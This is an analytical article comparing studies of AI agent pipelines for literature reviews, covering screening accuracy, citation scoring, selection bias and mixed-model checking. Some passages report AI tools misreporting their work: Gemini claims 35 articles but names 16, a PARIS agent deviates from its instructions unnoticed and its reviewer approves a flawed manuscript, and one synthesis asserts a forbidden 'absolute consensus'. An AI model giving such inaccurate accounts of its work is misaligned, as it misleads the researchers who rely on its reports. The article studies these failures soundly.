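The outlining agent reads up to 50 of the abstracts, drafts several outlines and merges them into one. It aims for about eight sections with four subsections each, and adds a description and some suggested papers for each section. Subsection writers then work in parallel. Each receives the papers closest to its description, at most a quarter of the total, and writes about 1,000 words. Because they work separately, two writers could use "sycophancy" in different senses.

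An editor agent removes repetition from the assembled draft and smooths the transitions, with instructions not to change the facts. A reviewer agent checks outlines and sections against published criteria for systematic reviews, such as completeness and clarity, and returns weak ones for revision. After three rounds, the pipeline moves on even if the reviewer still rejects the work.

The agents cite each paper by its full title, and a program replaces the titles with reference numbers at the end. Unlike a bare number, a title gives the model information about the paper's topic. Go and colleagues removed any invented titles before scoring, so their results do not show how often the agents invented one.

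### Who gave LiRA its scores

Go and colleagues tested LiRA on 125 computer science reviews from SciReviewGen, a public collection, and 125 reviews in 23 subjects from Elsevier's ScienceDirect. For each one, LiRA wrote a new review on the same topic from the references cited in the original. The researchers compared it with a single prompt and two other systems given the same task. MASS-Survey groups the references by similarity and writes the review in one pass, and AutoSurvey drafts an outline and then the subsections. All four used GPT-4o mini.

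| Score | Single prompt | MASS-Survey | AutoSurvey | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation quality (0–1), computer science | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Citation quality (0–1), ScienceDirect | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Writing quality (1–5), computer science | 3.72 | 3.83 | 3.78 | 4.13 |
| Writing quality (1–5), ScienceDirect | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.88 |

Language models gave every score in this table. GPT-4o mini, which had written the reviews, also judged whether the abstracts of the cited papers supported each claim. The citation score combines precision and recall, as OpenScholar's does, but it also penalises short reviews by multiplying recall by

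1 − e^(−0.01*n*),

where *n* is a system's average number of claims per review. A system that averages 50 claims keeps only 39% of its recall. If the single prompt produced short reviews, the penalty could explain part of its very low score. It cannot explain LiRA's lead over AutoSurvey, whose reviews were more than twice as long as LiRA's.

Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, rated the writing for coverage, structure and relevance. It graded structure using only the outlines. On the computer science reviews, LiRA scored 3.38 for structure, compared with 3.15 for the single prompt and 2.30 for AutoSurvey. LiRA's lead over the single prompt was larger in coverage (4.45 against 3.53).

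People judged a much smaller sample. Three experts compared 30 excerpts from LiRA's computer science reviews with excerpts from the human-written ones and preferred LiRA's. A team inside the company compared LiRA with AutoSurvey on 15 ScienceDirect topics and rated LiRA higher for structure but slightly lower for coverage and relevance. Both groups saw only a title, an outline and an excerpt, so they could not check the citations or notice missing papers. In one example that Go and colleagues print, an expert marked down the human review because its excerpt lacked the urban and hydrological modelling named in the title, although the outline next to the excerpt lists sections on both.

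### Changing the references and the reviewer

In normal use, LiRA does not start with a finished list of references, so Go and colleagues repeated the ScienceDirect test with a search tool that returned as many papers as the human review had cited. Most scores barely changed. The share of the human review's scientific terms that also appeared in LiRA's review fell significantly, from 17.0% to 15.2%. One writing score also fell significantly, by less than 0.06 points, but the paper reports it as coverage in the main results and as relevance in the appendix.

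Go and colleagues conclude that LiRA performs similarly with different references. But the scores would also stay the same if they hardly depended on which papers LiRA had read, and a grader that looks at breadth and organisation may well miss the absence of an important paper. This test has no citation score and no count of how many of the human authors' references the search found. That count would have been the most direct evidence of whether LiRA's selection was representative.

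A model may also be lenient when reviewing text it wrote. To test this, Go and colleagues replaced the reviewer with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The citation score rose from 0.76 to 0.77 on the computer science reviews and stayed at 0.73 on the others. Leniency may never have been much of a problem, a 4-billion-parameter model may be too weak to find more faults, or the reviewer may contribute little whichever model is used. Running LiRA without a reviewer would help to test the last explanation. Experiments designed around mixed models test for leniency more thoroughly than a single swap can.

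Go and colleagues removed only one existing role, the editor, and found that including the editor slightly lowered most scores but slightly improved coverage and relevance. They also tried adding an agent that analysed each abstract before the other agents saw it. This mostly lowered the scores, probably because an abstract is already a summary.

### How errors compound, and one attempt to stop them

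A review divided into stages can fail at any of them. Suppose that a team searches, screens, outlines, takes notes, writes and edits, and that each step is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all six steps are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

Twelve steps that are each right 95% of the time would all be right 54% of the time. If a check after every step repaired half of the errors and never damaged correct work, each step would be right 97.5% of the time, and six steps would all be right 86% of the time.

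In practice, errors are not independent. If the search misses a group of papers, the outline is likely to omit their subject too. One wrong step also doesn't always ruin a review, since a bad note may affect only one sentence. The calculation shows why a chain of good agents can produce a flawed report, but it can't be used to predict how many reports will be flawed.

*Multi-Agent Taskforce Collaboration* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a review of emotion recognition from brain recordings to show how an error in one step can affect the next. When the search missed the relevant papers, the outline went wrong, and the draft could then drift from its topic. The paper's system has a manager and four agents, one each for searching, outlining, locating facts and drafting. It groups agents that handle neighbouring steps into "taskforces" so that they can correct each other's work.

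The first taskforce handles searching and outlining. After a broad search, the outlining agent proposes subtopics from the titles and abstracts. If a subtopic needs more than 500 words, the agents search for it separately and divide it further. In a review of sycophancy, for example, the first search might find a paper on personalisation, a subject that a fixed set of sub-questions could miss. The second search would then look for more papers on personalisation.

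In the second taskforce, one agent extracts passages from the papers and another writes a draft from them. The first agent then searches the papers again for passages that support or improve the draft. They repeat this up to four times, or until two successive drafts are nearly the same. Returning to the papers means the agents can restore a qualifier that the first set of passages left out. However, looking for support for an existing sentence has the same weakness as the verifier in Tsondo's pipeline, which could find a real paper for a doubtful claim. The process can also end with a mistake still in the draft, because the stopping rule is based on whether the wording has stopped changing.

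In the third type of taskforce, the manager works with each agent in turn. The manager comments on the agent's output, and the agent revises it. When commenting, the manager draws on earlier comments that led to few further revisions.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with three others (a simple retrieval system, AutoSurvey and SurveyX) on 20 topics in language-model research. Citation recall and precision mean much the same here as in OpenScholar's tests.

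| Reviews of 64,000 tokens | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval system | 68.8% | 62.0% |
| AutoSurvey | 82.3% | 77.4% |
| SurveyX | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Taskforce system | 97.3% | 87.9% |

These are large gains, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the taskforce system's reviews and graded the results, and comparing whole systems cannot show which taskforce helped. The evidence that errors compound is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the simple retrieval system got worse as reviews grew longer, with recall falling from 78.1% at 8,000 tokens to 68.8% at 64,000. But its recall was 79.9% at 32,000 tokens, and AutoSurvey's recall hardly changed with length. A longer review may just have more separate sections, with no more steps behind each one.

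Citation scores would not reveal the failure in the brain-recording example either, because a draft on the wrong subject can cite its sources accurately. A relevance score could detect it, but at this length every system scored between 4.66 and 4.98 out of 5 for relevance.

### What ReviewPilot records

Systematic reviewers deal with early mistakes partly by documenting every choice. PRISMA 2020, the standard for reporting such reviews, has a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram showing how many records the reviewers found, excluded and kept. Most AI research tools deliver only a report and its citations, so a reader cannot see which papers the tool rejected.

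*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows PRISMA from the search to a table of extracted information. A lead agent coordinates four others, which design the search, write instructions specific to the review, screen papers and extract information. Elicit, a commercial tool, also gives exclusion reasons and supporting quotations.

The screening agent reads each title and abstract, chooses one of five labels from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and gives a one-sentence reason naming the rule it applied. Only papers labelled "definitely exclude" or "probably exclude" drop out. For each remaining paper, the extraction agent reads the full text and fills in the fields of the table, adding an exact quotation and page number for each value. An ordinary program then searches the paper for the quotation and marks the field as verified if the quotation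 is there. "Verified" means only that the words appear in the paper, so someone still has to judge whether they support the value.

In ReviewPilot, the researcher has to confirm the screening criteria and guidance before screening starts, and the fields and coding rules before extraction. They can reverse a screening decision or correct a value if they give a reason. ReviewPilot keeps the original decision or value and marks results that depended on it as outdated until it reruns the steps that produced them. This deals with one form of compounding error, in which somebody corrects an early mistake but its consequences stay in the report.

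### How accurately ReviewPilot screens and extracts

For the main test, Xue and colleagues used 5,614 records on four diseases. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had already screened these records and included 854 of them. Xue and colleagues compared ReviewPilot with a single prompt and with AgentSLR, an earlier agent system built for epidemiology, on three models.

The main measure, macro F1, averages how well a method handles papers it should include and papers it should exclude. ReviewPilot scored 0.757 to 0.776, AgentSLR 0.654 to 0.717 and the single prompt 0.567 to 0.696. But someone doing a review usually cares more about missing a relevant paper than about reading an irrelevant one, and macro F1 doesn't separate these two errors.

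The published figures are enough to separate the two. Macro recall (*M*) is the average of the share of relevant papers kept and the share of irrelevant papers excluded. If *k* is the share of all records kept and *q* the share that are irrelevant (here 0.848), then

share of relevant papers kept = *k* + (2*M* − 1)*q*.

For ReviewPilot on GPT-6 Luna this gives 0.274 + 0.722 × 0.848 ≈ 0.89.

| Model | Single prompt | AgentSLR | ReviewPilot |
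|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 91% of relevant papers (35% of all records) | 90% (33%) | 89% (27%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95% (45%) | 91% (33%) | 87% (26%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97% (54%) | 96% (42%) | 91% (29%) |

On every model, ReviewPilot missed more relevant papers than either competitor. Its higher score comes from excluding many more irrelevant ones. With GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, a researcher using the single prompt would read about 3,000 papers in full and miss about 22 relevant ones. With ReviewPilot, they would read about 1,650 and miss about 77. ReviewPilot is the better choice if reading time is scarce. The lenient prompt may be better for a small field, such as research on one alignment method, where a single missed paper could change the conclusion. A ReviewPilot user could presumably find some of the missing papers among those labelled "probably exclude".

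ReviewPilot and the single prompt scored closer together on extraction. Xue and colleagues compared the values extracted for five fields in 178 papers with the experts' values. ReviewPilot's F1 was 0.777 to 0.788, 1.5 to 1.7 points above the single prompt's. But it gave a fully correct value with a quotation that appears in the paper in 70 to 71% of cases, compared with 53 to 56% for the single prompt. With GPT-6 Luna, ReviewPilot scored 0.916 on whether a paper's code was available but only 0.574 on which public health measures a model included, a field with 17 possible values.

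All these figures are probably optimistic, because Xue and colleagues used scores on the same records to improve ReviewPilot. Each figure also comes from a single run. In a separate test on a topic closer to alignment, two members of the team independently screened 90 records on language models in human–computer interaction. Their agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. ReviewPilot's agreement with them was 0.67 and 0.79, about the same as their agreement with each other.

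The complete review on that subject started with 2,241 records and ended with 752 studies. The researcher reinstated three studies that ReviewPilot had wrongly excluded, and the system could not obtain another 153 reports. ReviewPilot searched PubMed, OpenAlex and a preprint server, so a similar review of alignment would miss most forum posts unless someone added them.

### What PARIS's own records revealed

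*PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) divides a review among 15 agents under a "conductor" that runs in Claude Code. The agents communicate only through saved files, which hold the exact search queries, a relevance score from 0 to 10 for each paper and a reason for every decision. The pipeline stops three times for a person to decide on borderline papers, the adequacy of the collection and the outline.

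Cruz and colleagues have not compared PARIS with human reviews, so nobody knows how accurate its screening or writing is. By their count, PARIS fully supports 8 of the 27 PRISMA items, partly supports 11 and does not support the other 8, which include assessing bias in the studies. But they audited the files from two complete runs and published the failures they found, which makes PARIS a good source of examples of compounding error.

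One run reviewed AI methods for writing systematic reviews. For most queries to one database, the search agent collected only the first five or six results. It also saved one-sentence paraphrases instead of the abstracts, and the later agents screened and analysed the paraphrases. Four files each gave a different total for the included papers: 114, 117, 123 and 125. The conductor checked that each file existed but not that the agent had followed its instructions, so the run continued. The reviewer agent missed the conflicting totals and recommended accepting the 8,650-word manuscript with minor revisions.

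The other run, about chatbots and university students, shows the value and the weakness of the human checkpoints. Before the writing began, PARIS reported that only one of its 79 papers was from before 2023 and that none covered older, rule-based chatbots. The researcher asked for another search, and the final 100 papers included 19 from before 2023. This is one of the few cases in which a system flagged its own selection as unrepresentative and a person acted on the warning.

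At the checkpoint for borderline papers, however, the researcher told the conductor to decide. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule and decided on all 72 papers, disagreeing with the screening agent on 15. The log records this, but a reader who knew only that PARIS has a human checkpoint would assume that a person had made those decisions.

PARIS also gives each collection a quality score out of 100, which rose from 74.6 to 81.9 after the extra search. The same final collection scores 74.0 under a different setting for how many references two papers must share to be linked. A collection can score well even when relevant studies are missing. The specific warning about papers from before 2023 was more useful than the score.

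Cruz and colleagues want to move more of the rules from the agents' instructions into ordinary code. In the chatbot run, the conductor recalculated the totals from the decision log at each step, and the totals in the screening files stayed consistent.

### Does dividing the roles help?

None of these tests shows that several specialised agents review literature better than one agent with the same budget. LiRA beat a single prompt, but its agents made many more calls to the model and could revise their work up to three times. A single agent that could outline, write and revise in the same way might have done as well. PARIS has no comparison with a single agent.

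ReviewPilot comes closest to a fair test because its costs were nearer to those of the single prompt. Extraction cost 5% to 72% more, depending on the model, not counting the cost of writing the coding rules. But the small gain may come from those rules, which one agent drafts after looking at up to 25 of the papers. Xue and colleagues could test this by giving the single prompt the same rules.

Controlled evidence on team structure comes from tasks other than literature review. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same limit on total steps. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns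 and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the work in rounds. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and discussion among the agents.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% |
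| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts that agents can research separately. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before, and a single agent could make an object in three moves. A team used up its steps on coordination, assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see. Web search is the most similar of these tasks to finding papers. The best team gained 2.9 points on it, and a centralised team, which is structured most like the systems above, gained almost nothing.

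Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers the teams give. Kim and colleagues find that teams fail tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Teams in which some agent checks the work before combining it do better on both measures.

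Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% figure is a rough guide. Newer models will pass it on more tasks, so teams would have less to add. They varied how agents communicate but not how specialised they are, so even this study does not test dividing the work among an outliner, a writer and a reviewer.

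If the pattern carries over to literature reviews, screening should gain most from extra agents, because they can judge thousands of abstracts separately. Comparing what two papers mean by "sycophancy" is closer to the Minecraft task, because one agent needs to read both. A sensible design might use many agents to screen and take notes, then one agent with access to the papers to write the argument.

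## AI-written reviews compared with expert reviews: three studies

Language models gave most of the scores for LiRA and the taskforce system, and the people who judged LiRA saw only excerpts. Three other studies, none of them about alignment, relied on experts who knew the literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial AI tools against a published review of a weather pattern. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of research on food systems written with different amounts of human help. *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) let medical experts steer a team of agents while it read.

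### Finding the papers

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. In 2025, three meteorologists led by David Schultz published a review of how researchers use the term. They found 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the exact phrase. Four are specifically about the plume, 14 make it integral to their argument, and 84 mention it in passing. Al Kalbani and colleagues, including Schultz, could use this list to count what an AI tool missed.

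Five tools received the same prompt, without access to the expert review. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that run on the user's own computer and can use its browser. The other three are online assistants in their research modes.

| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
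| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |

Together they found 57. Gemini claimed 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

The main obstacle was access to articles. When the researchers signed in to their university library and repeated the prompt, the number of articles rose from 42 to 82 for Codex and from 15 to 79 for Claude Code. Most of the new articles came from journals on Wiley's platform, where Claude Code's count rose from 12 of 62 articles to 53. These results come from single runs, and signing in also let the agents past some websites that had blocked them, so the increase can't be attributed to subscriptions alone.

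Free articles could also be inaccessible. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Without the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which the site did not block, found eight. In the journal *Weather*, many articles from before about 2005 are online only as scanned images, so a search cannot match phrases in them. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", compared with 183 from Google Scholar, which searches full texts.

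These barriers skewed the results towards recent work. The five tools found 78% of the articles published from 2020 onwards but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. No tool listed a 1998 article in *Weather*, one of the four specifically about the plume. Even with the library login, Claude Code found only 39% of the articles from before 2000, compared with 93% of those from 2020 onwards.

A reader who saw only the tools' lists would find real, relevant articles but no sign that a publisher had blocked the tool. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore recommend reading the tool's search record to see where it was blocked, and checking separately for older articles and for publishers missing from the results.

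### Telling a study from a mention

In the interpretation step, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads) received all 102 articles as PDFs, so access no longer mattered. Each tool filled in a table with one row per article, including whether the article discusses the plume in substance or only mentions it.

Codex, NotebookLM and Claude Code all recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled 79%, 77% and 40% of the passing mentions, respectively, as substantial. Codex called 84 of the 102 articles substantial, and 18 of those 84 (21%) were. If it had called every article substantial, it would have been right 18% of the time.

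The same tools copied text accurately. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the article, and NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. Each row of the table gave a quotation and a page number, which let a script do the checking. A team that checked only its quotations would have found almost no errors but still greatly overstated how many researchers had studied the plume.

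People can prevent some of these mistakes by setting precise criteria and trying them on a few papers first. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a search through 445 papers for studies conducted in the "software industry". A human judge kept 33, but two models accepted 228 between them, because almost any claim of relevance to industry was enough. A request for papers "on sycophancy" could go wrong in the same way if a model accepts every paper that lists sycophancy among the faults of chatbots.

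### One model, two pictures of a field

Lahlou and colleagues studied how papers are chosen for a review after the search. They collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable, partly by hand and partly with AI tools. Two researchers rated each paper's relevance and agreed on the best 31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the papers, and only six of its top 31 were on the researchers' list. Two random selections of 31 papers from the 280 would share three or four on average, and six or more about one time in nine.

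Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review from each list, using the same prompt. The review based on its own list was mainstream and technocratic, and was built around the field's dominant theory, in which innovations grow in protected niches and then change the established system. The review based on the researchers' list was a critical one about power, inequality and the political nature of food governance, although the prompt had asked for neither slant.

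The review based on Claude's selection of papers ended by calling for research on power and on experiences in the Global South. The other review cited existing work on both. A reader of the first review could have spent months trying to fill a gap that appeared only because Claude's selection left out this work.

Accurate citations do not prevent this. Suppose 60 papers report that a method reduces sycophancy and 40 report that it also makes models stubborn. A team that reads ten papers, nine of them from the larger group, can describe each one correctly and still conclude that the method has few known drawbacks. Lahlou and colleagues call the unnoticed loss of relevant papers the "bias of ignorance". Lahlou tested for it by not telling his colleagues about a less common theory that he thought fitted their evidence well. The theory never came up in their AI-assisted process.

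The critical review also had weaknesses. It listed objections to the dominant theory without explaining the theory. It also reported that nature conservation provides less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, and used this to question whether market-based change is viable. The figure is correct, so checking only the number would not reveal a problem, but in the source paper Zwartkruis and colleagues use it to show that subsidies have been essential.

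This is a single qualitative comparison by people who know the topic and have views about it. They ran the prompt once on each list, so chance may account for some of the contrast. The two researchers agreed only moderately before they discussed their ratings (a Cohen's kappa of 0.31), so another pair might have chosen different papers and got a review unlike either of these. The comparison shows that the choice of papers can change a review's conclusion, but it doesn't show how often that happens or that the researchers' selection was the representative one.

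*Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citation sentences written by models and by scholars for the same place in a paper. It found that the models' bias in choosing sources depends on the purpose of the citation and is not a uniform preference for popular papers. Lahlou and colleagues think models favour mainstream work because it dominates their training data, but this finding suggests that their view is too simple. The models also softened criticism that a scholar might have made, which could make a field look more settled than it is.

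Feedback can shift a review too. Lahlou edited the critical review and asked Claude to compare the versions, then to make the improvements it had suggested. The text became steadily more radical, until one version suggested that real change may require land occupations and food riots. The text also kept the "transformation paradox", an idea Lahlou had come up with while editing, alongside findings from the literature. Lahlou noticed the shift because the text went beyond his own views, and he had Claude tone it down. A team of agents whose critic and writer exchange drafts for several rounds could drift similarly, perhaps without anyone who knows the field checking the drafts.

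### Why a synthesis is a list of claims to verify

In the synthesis step of the Spanish-plume test, the three tools answered ten questions about the 102 articles. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written them.

| Tool | Accuracy (Schultz / Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Schultz / Anderson-Frey) | Articles cited |
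|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 2.5 | 79 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 / 3.7 | 3.4 / 2.3 | 41 |
| Codex | 3.7 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 2.4 | 27 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, but they gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently. Schultz may also have been too close to the material. The low scores for insight may be partly due to the prompt, which had many rules against unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation.

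Checking citations would not catch some of the errors the reviewers found. One synthesis said that a stream of warm air brought cooler air. Another claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade claims of consensus that the articles did not demonstrate. One described the plume as warm and moist, repeating an error in several of the 102 articles. The 1968 article that first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the synthesis against the articles that make the error would have made the description seem correct.

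Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check such a synthesis claim by claim rather than revise it like a draft. People revising a draft tend to improve the wording and accept the content, and fluent, confident sentences give them little reason to question it. Working from a list of claims makes them judge each one separately, and they can then work out the argument and its emphasis afresh.

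*LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) is more favourable to AI-written drafts. Experts gave every AI-generated review at least a good mark, and the paper recommends such reviews as first drafts for people to revise, even though they left out influential studies. Lahlou and colleagues' experience supports the stricter advice. The critical review omitted 11 of the 31 papers it was supposed to cover, with no indication that they were missing. Annabelle Gouttebroze spent eight hours finding the gaps and working the papers in, and the team thought drafting a review from existing notes would normally take less time. The edited version was more than twice as long as the original.

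The tools seemed to do best at proposing future work. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that authors had already named, but Codex and Claude Code inferred others and came close to the published review's recommendations, such as tracing where the air comes from and studying plumes that produce no storms. However, the prompt had directed the tools to several of the review's topics, including the origin of the air. The review had also been public for more than a year, so it may have been in the models' training data. All three tools also strayed from the plume into broader subjects.

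### Steering the agents while they read

InsightAgent, a system built by Qiu and colleagues, lets people intervene earlier than in the studies above, where they mostly corrected finished text. It displays a collection of medical articles as dots on a circular map, with the most relevant near the centre and similar articles close together. It divides the map into clusters, nine on average, and gives each to an agent. Each agent starts near the centre and works outwards, choosing each article from the eight nearest to the last one. It decides whether the article meets the criteria, summarises it and merges the summary with earlier ones. A diagram links every combined finding to the articles behind it.

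A user can drag an agent to an article it missed, send it a message, or edit its instructions, such as the criteria for including a study. The agent then reconsiders its notes.

Nine medical experts tested InsightAgent on the topics of 15 published reviews. Qiu and colleagues rebuilt each review's collection of candidate articles, which ranged in size from 72 to 7,356, and measured how many of the published review's studies InsightAgent selected. Experts also scored the text it wrote on a scale where the published review counted as 100.

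| Model and mode | Relevant studies found | Selected studies that were relevant | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 71.1% | 51.9% | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o with an expert | 98.5% | 79.8% | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.3 alone | 66.4% | 62.4% | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.3 with an expert | 87.9% | 80.1% | 70.2 |

The published reviews included 23 studies on average. At these rates, GPT-4o without an expert would miss about seven of them and include 15 irrelevant ones. With an expert, it would miss fewer than one and include about six irrelevant ones. Dividing the articles among agents also helped, since a single GPT-4o agent without an expert found only 60.9% of the relevant studies.

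The gain from human steering is large, but the test probably overstates it. The experts knew the topics and may have known some of the studies, or even the published review, before they started. Qiu and colleagues also don't mention blinding the scorers to which reports an expert had steered. The collections came from the published search strategies, so nobody tested whether an expert would have noticed papers that the search had missed.

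Steering also left faults in the synthesis. Experts judged that 18 of 59 reports made with GPT-4o (31%) gave too little attention to differences in study strength, and that 7 (12%) misrepresented their sources. The system reads only titles and abstracts and cannot pool results statistically.

### What an expert's time buys

An InsightAgent session with a user took about an hour and a half, compared with a few minutes when the system ran alone. Sessions with a user identified 27 percentage points more of the relevant studies, and the resulting reviews scored 17 points higher for quality. The title's comparison with "months" is less fair, because a published systematic review usually involves designing the search, reading full texts and assessing bias. InsightAgent starts with a finished collection and produces something like an extended abstract.

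Setting criteria in an agent's instructions seems to improve the report most for the least effort. The experts rarely edited these instructions, but doing so clearly improved the report's coverage of the relevant findings. In one session, on the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, a participant dragged agents to articles 15 times and sent 24 messages but edited the instructions once. Dragging an agent to a missed article brought smaller but consistent gains. Messages helped less on average, partly because some users only asked questions.

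Choosing papers takes more work, because someone has to read enough of them to judge. Lahlou and colleagues kept this manageable by reading in stages. They dropped some papers after reading the abstract and an AI summary, skimmed the introduction, methods and conclusion of others, and read in full only those that were central or that the AI had summarised badly. They consider this sorting the best use of a language model in a review. However, a poor summary could lead someone to drop a paper they should have read.

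A script can check the quotations, so people can look for accurate figures that are misused, such as the one about Dutch farms. They can also quickly compare sample sizes and numbers of interviews with the paper, which Lahlou and colleagues found to be the most effective way to spot unreliable summaries.

Judging the synthesis is the hardest part of a review to speed up. It took a storm researcher to notice that warm air could not have a cooling effect, and it took Lahlou's knowledge of the field to notice the absence of a theory that no search had returned. This kind of knowledge comes from reading the literature, which is the work the tools are supposed to reduce. An expert can therefore save time with an AI-written review, but a newcomer may save time only by accepting errors they cannot see. Neither Lahlou's team nor Al Kalbani's measured the total time saved compared with a review done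 entirely by hand.

### Preprints, forums and blocked pages

Subscriptions should be less of an obstacle in alignment research, since anyone can read much of the work on preprint servers and forums. But free websites can still block agents, as the American Meteorological Society's did. An agent team should record every page it couldn't open, so that a researcher can see whether a whole forum or a lab's blog is missing.

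Searching only titles and abstracts is likely to be a bigger problem in AI safety than it was in medicine, because forum posts often have no abstract and the relevant result may be halfway down the page or in a comment. InsightAgent would need a different way to place such posts on its map, and an agent that judged them by their opening paragraphs could easily exclude relevant ones.

The tools' confusion of mentions with studies should carry over to AI safety almost unchanged, because it happened when they had the full text. Selection effects should carry over too, and may be stronger because the field's academic papers and forum posts often come from different communities. A researcher could test for these effects by copying Lahlou's design and having the same model write one review from peer-reviewed papers and another from preprints and forum posts. If the reviews reach different conclusions,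 someone who knows both literatures has to decide why.

The Spanish-plume test would also be easy to repeat. The 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept could serve as the known list, though it couldn't be used to check for missing forum posts, because their review excluded them. The 70 papers on sycophancy that Ye and colleagues sorted are a closer match, because they had to contain a particular word, as in the Spanish-plume test. Neither list is complete, so a specialist would have to check any extra papers an agent team found before counting them as mistakes.

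## Mixing models from different providers: three experiments

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Some teams therefore take their models from different providers, in the hope that these models fail on different items. Suppose that one checker misses a share *p* of the errors in a draft and another misses a share *q*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share of errors that both miss is

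*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If each checker misses 20% of errors, 4% get past both when *r* is 0 and 12% when *r* is 0.5. At 0.5, the second checker catches only 40% of the errors the first missed, instead of 80%.

A mixed team can also beat a same-model team for reasons unrelated to correlation. One of its models may be better at an important role. With *r* at 0.5, replacing one of the two checkers with a model that misses only 10% of errors lowers the joint miss rate from 12% to 8%. Halving the correlation to 0.25, with each checker's own miss rate unchanged, also gives 8%, so the result alone does not show which change produced it. The mixed team may also use more computation than the model it is compared with.

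Three experiments from 2026 help to separate these explanations, although none of them involves reviewing literature.

### Three models in three roles

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agent teams on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that require calling software tools. In each team, a planner lists the steps, a verifier checks the plan and an executor carries it out. The verifier looks for parts of the request that the plan leaves out, steps the executor cannot run, and steps that need a result no earlier step produces. It approves the plan unless it finds a concrete defect, and the planner can revise it up to twice.

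| Planner | Verifier | Executor | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.3% | $0.050 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 |
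| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 |

The best team used three models from three companies and scored 83.8%, while the three teams that used one model in all three roles scored 68.7% to 72.4%. The best team also cost less than two of the single-model teams, so higher spending does not explain its lead over those two.

Most of the 15.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 comes from the executor. Replacing GPT-5.4 with MiniMax-M2.7 in that role alone raised accuracy from 68.7% to 80.4%, a gain of 11.7 points. GPT-5.4 was still checking its own plans, so the gain came from MiniMax-M2.7 carrying out those plans better than GPT-5.4 does, not from a more independent check.

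The four teams with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor give a fairer test of mixed checking. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each plan once and verify once in both the mixed pair of teams and the unmixed pair, so their individual strengths should roughly cancel out. The mixed teams averaged 79.6% and the unmixed ones 77.5%. Mixing could explain this difference of about 2 points, but Jiang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a single score in their two-agent tests at 2 to 3 points.

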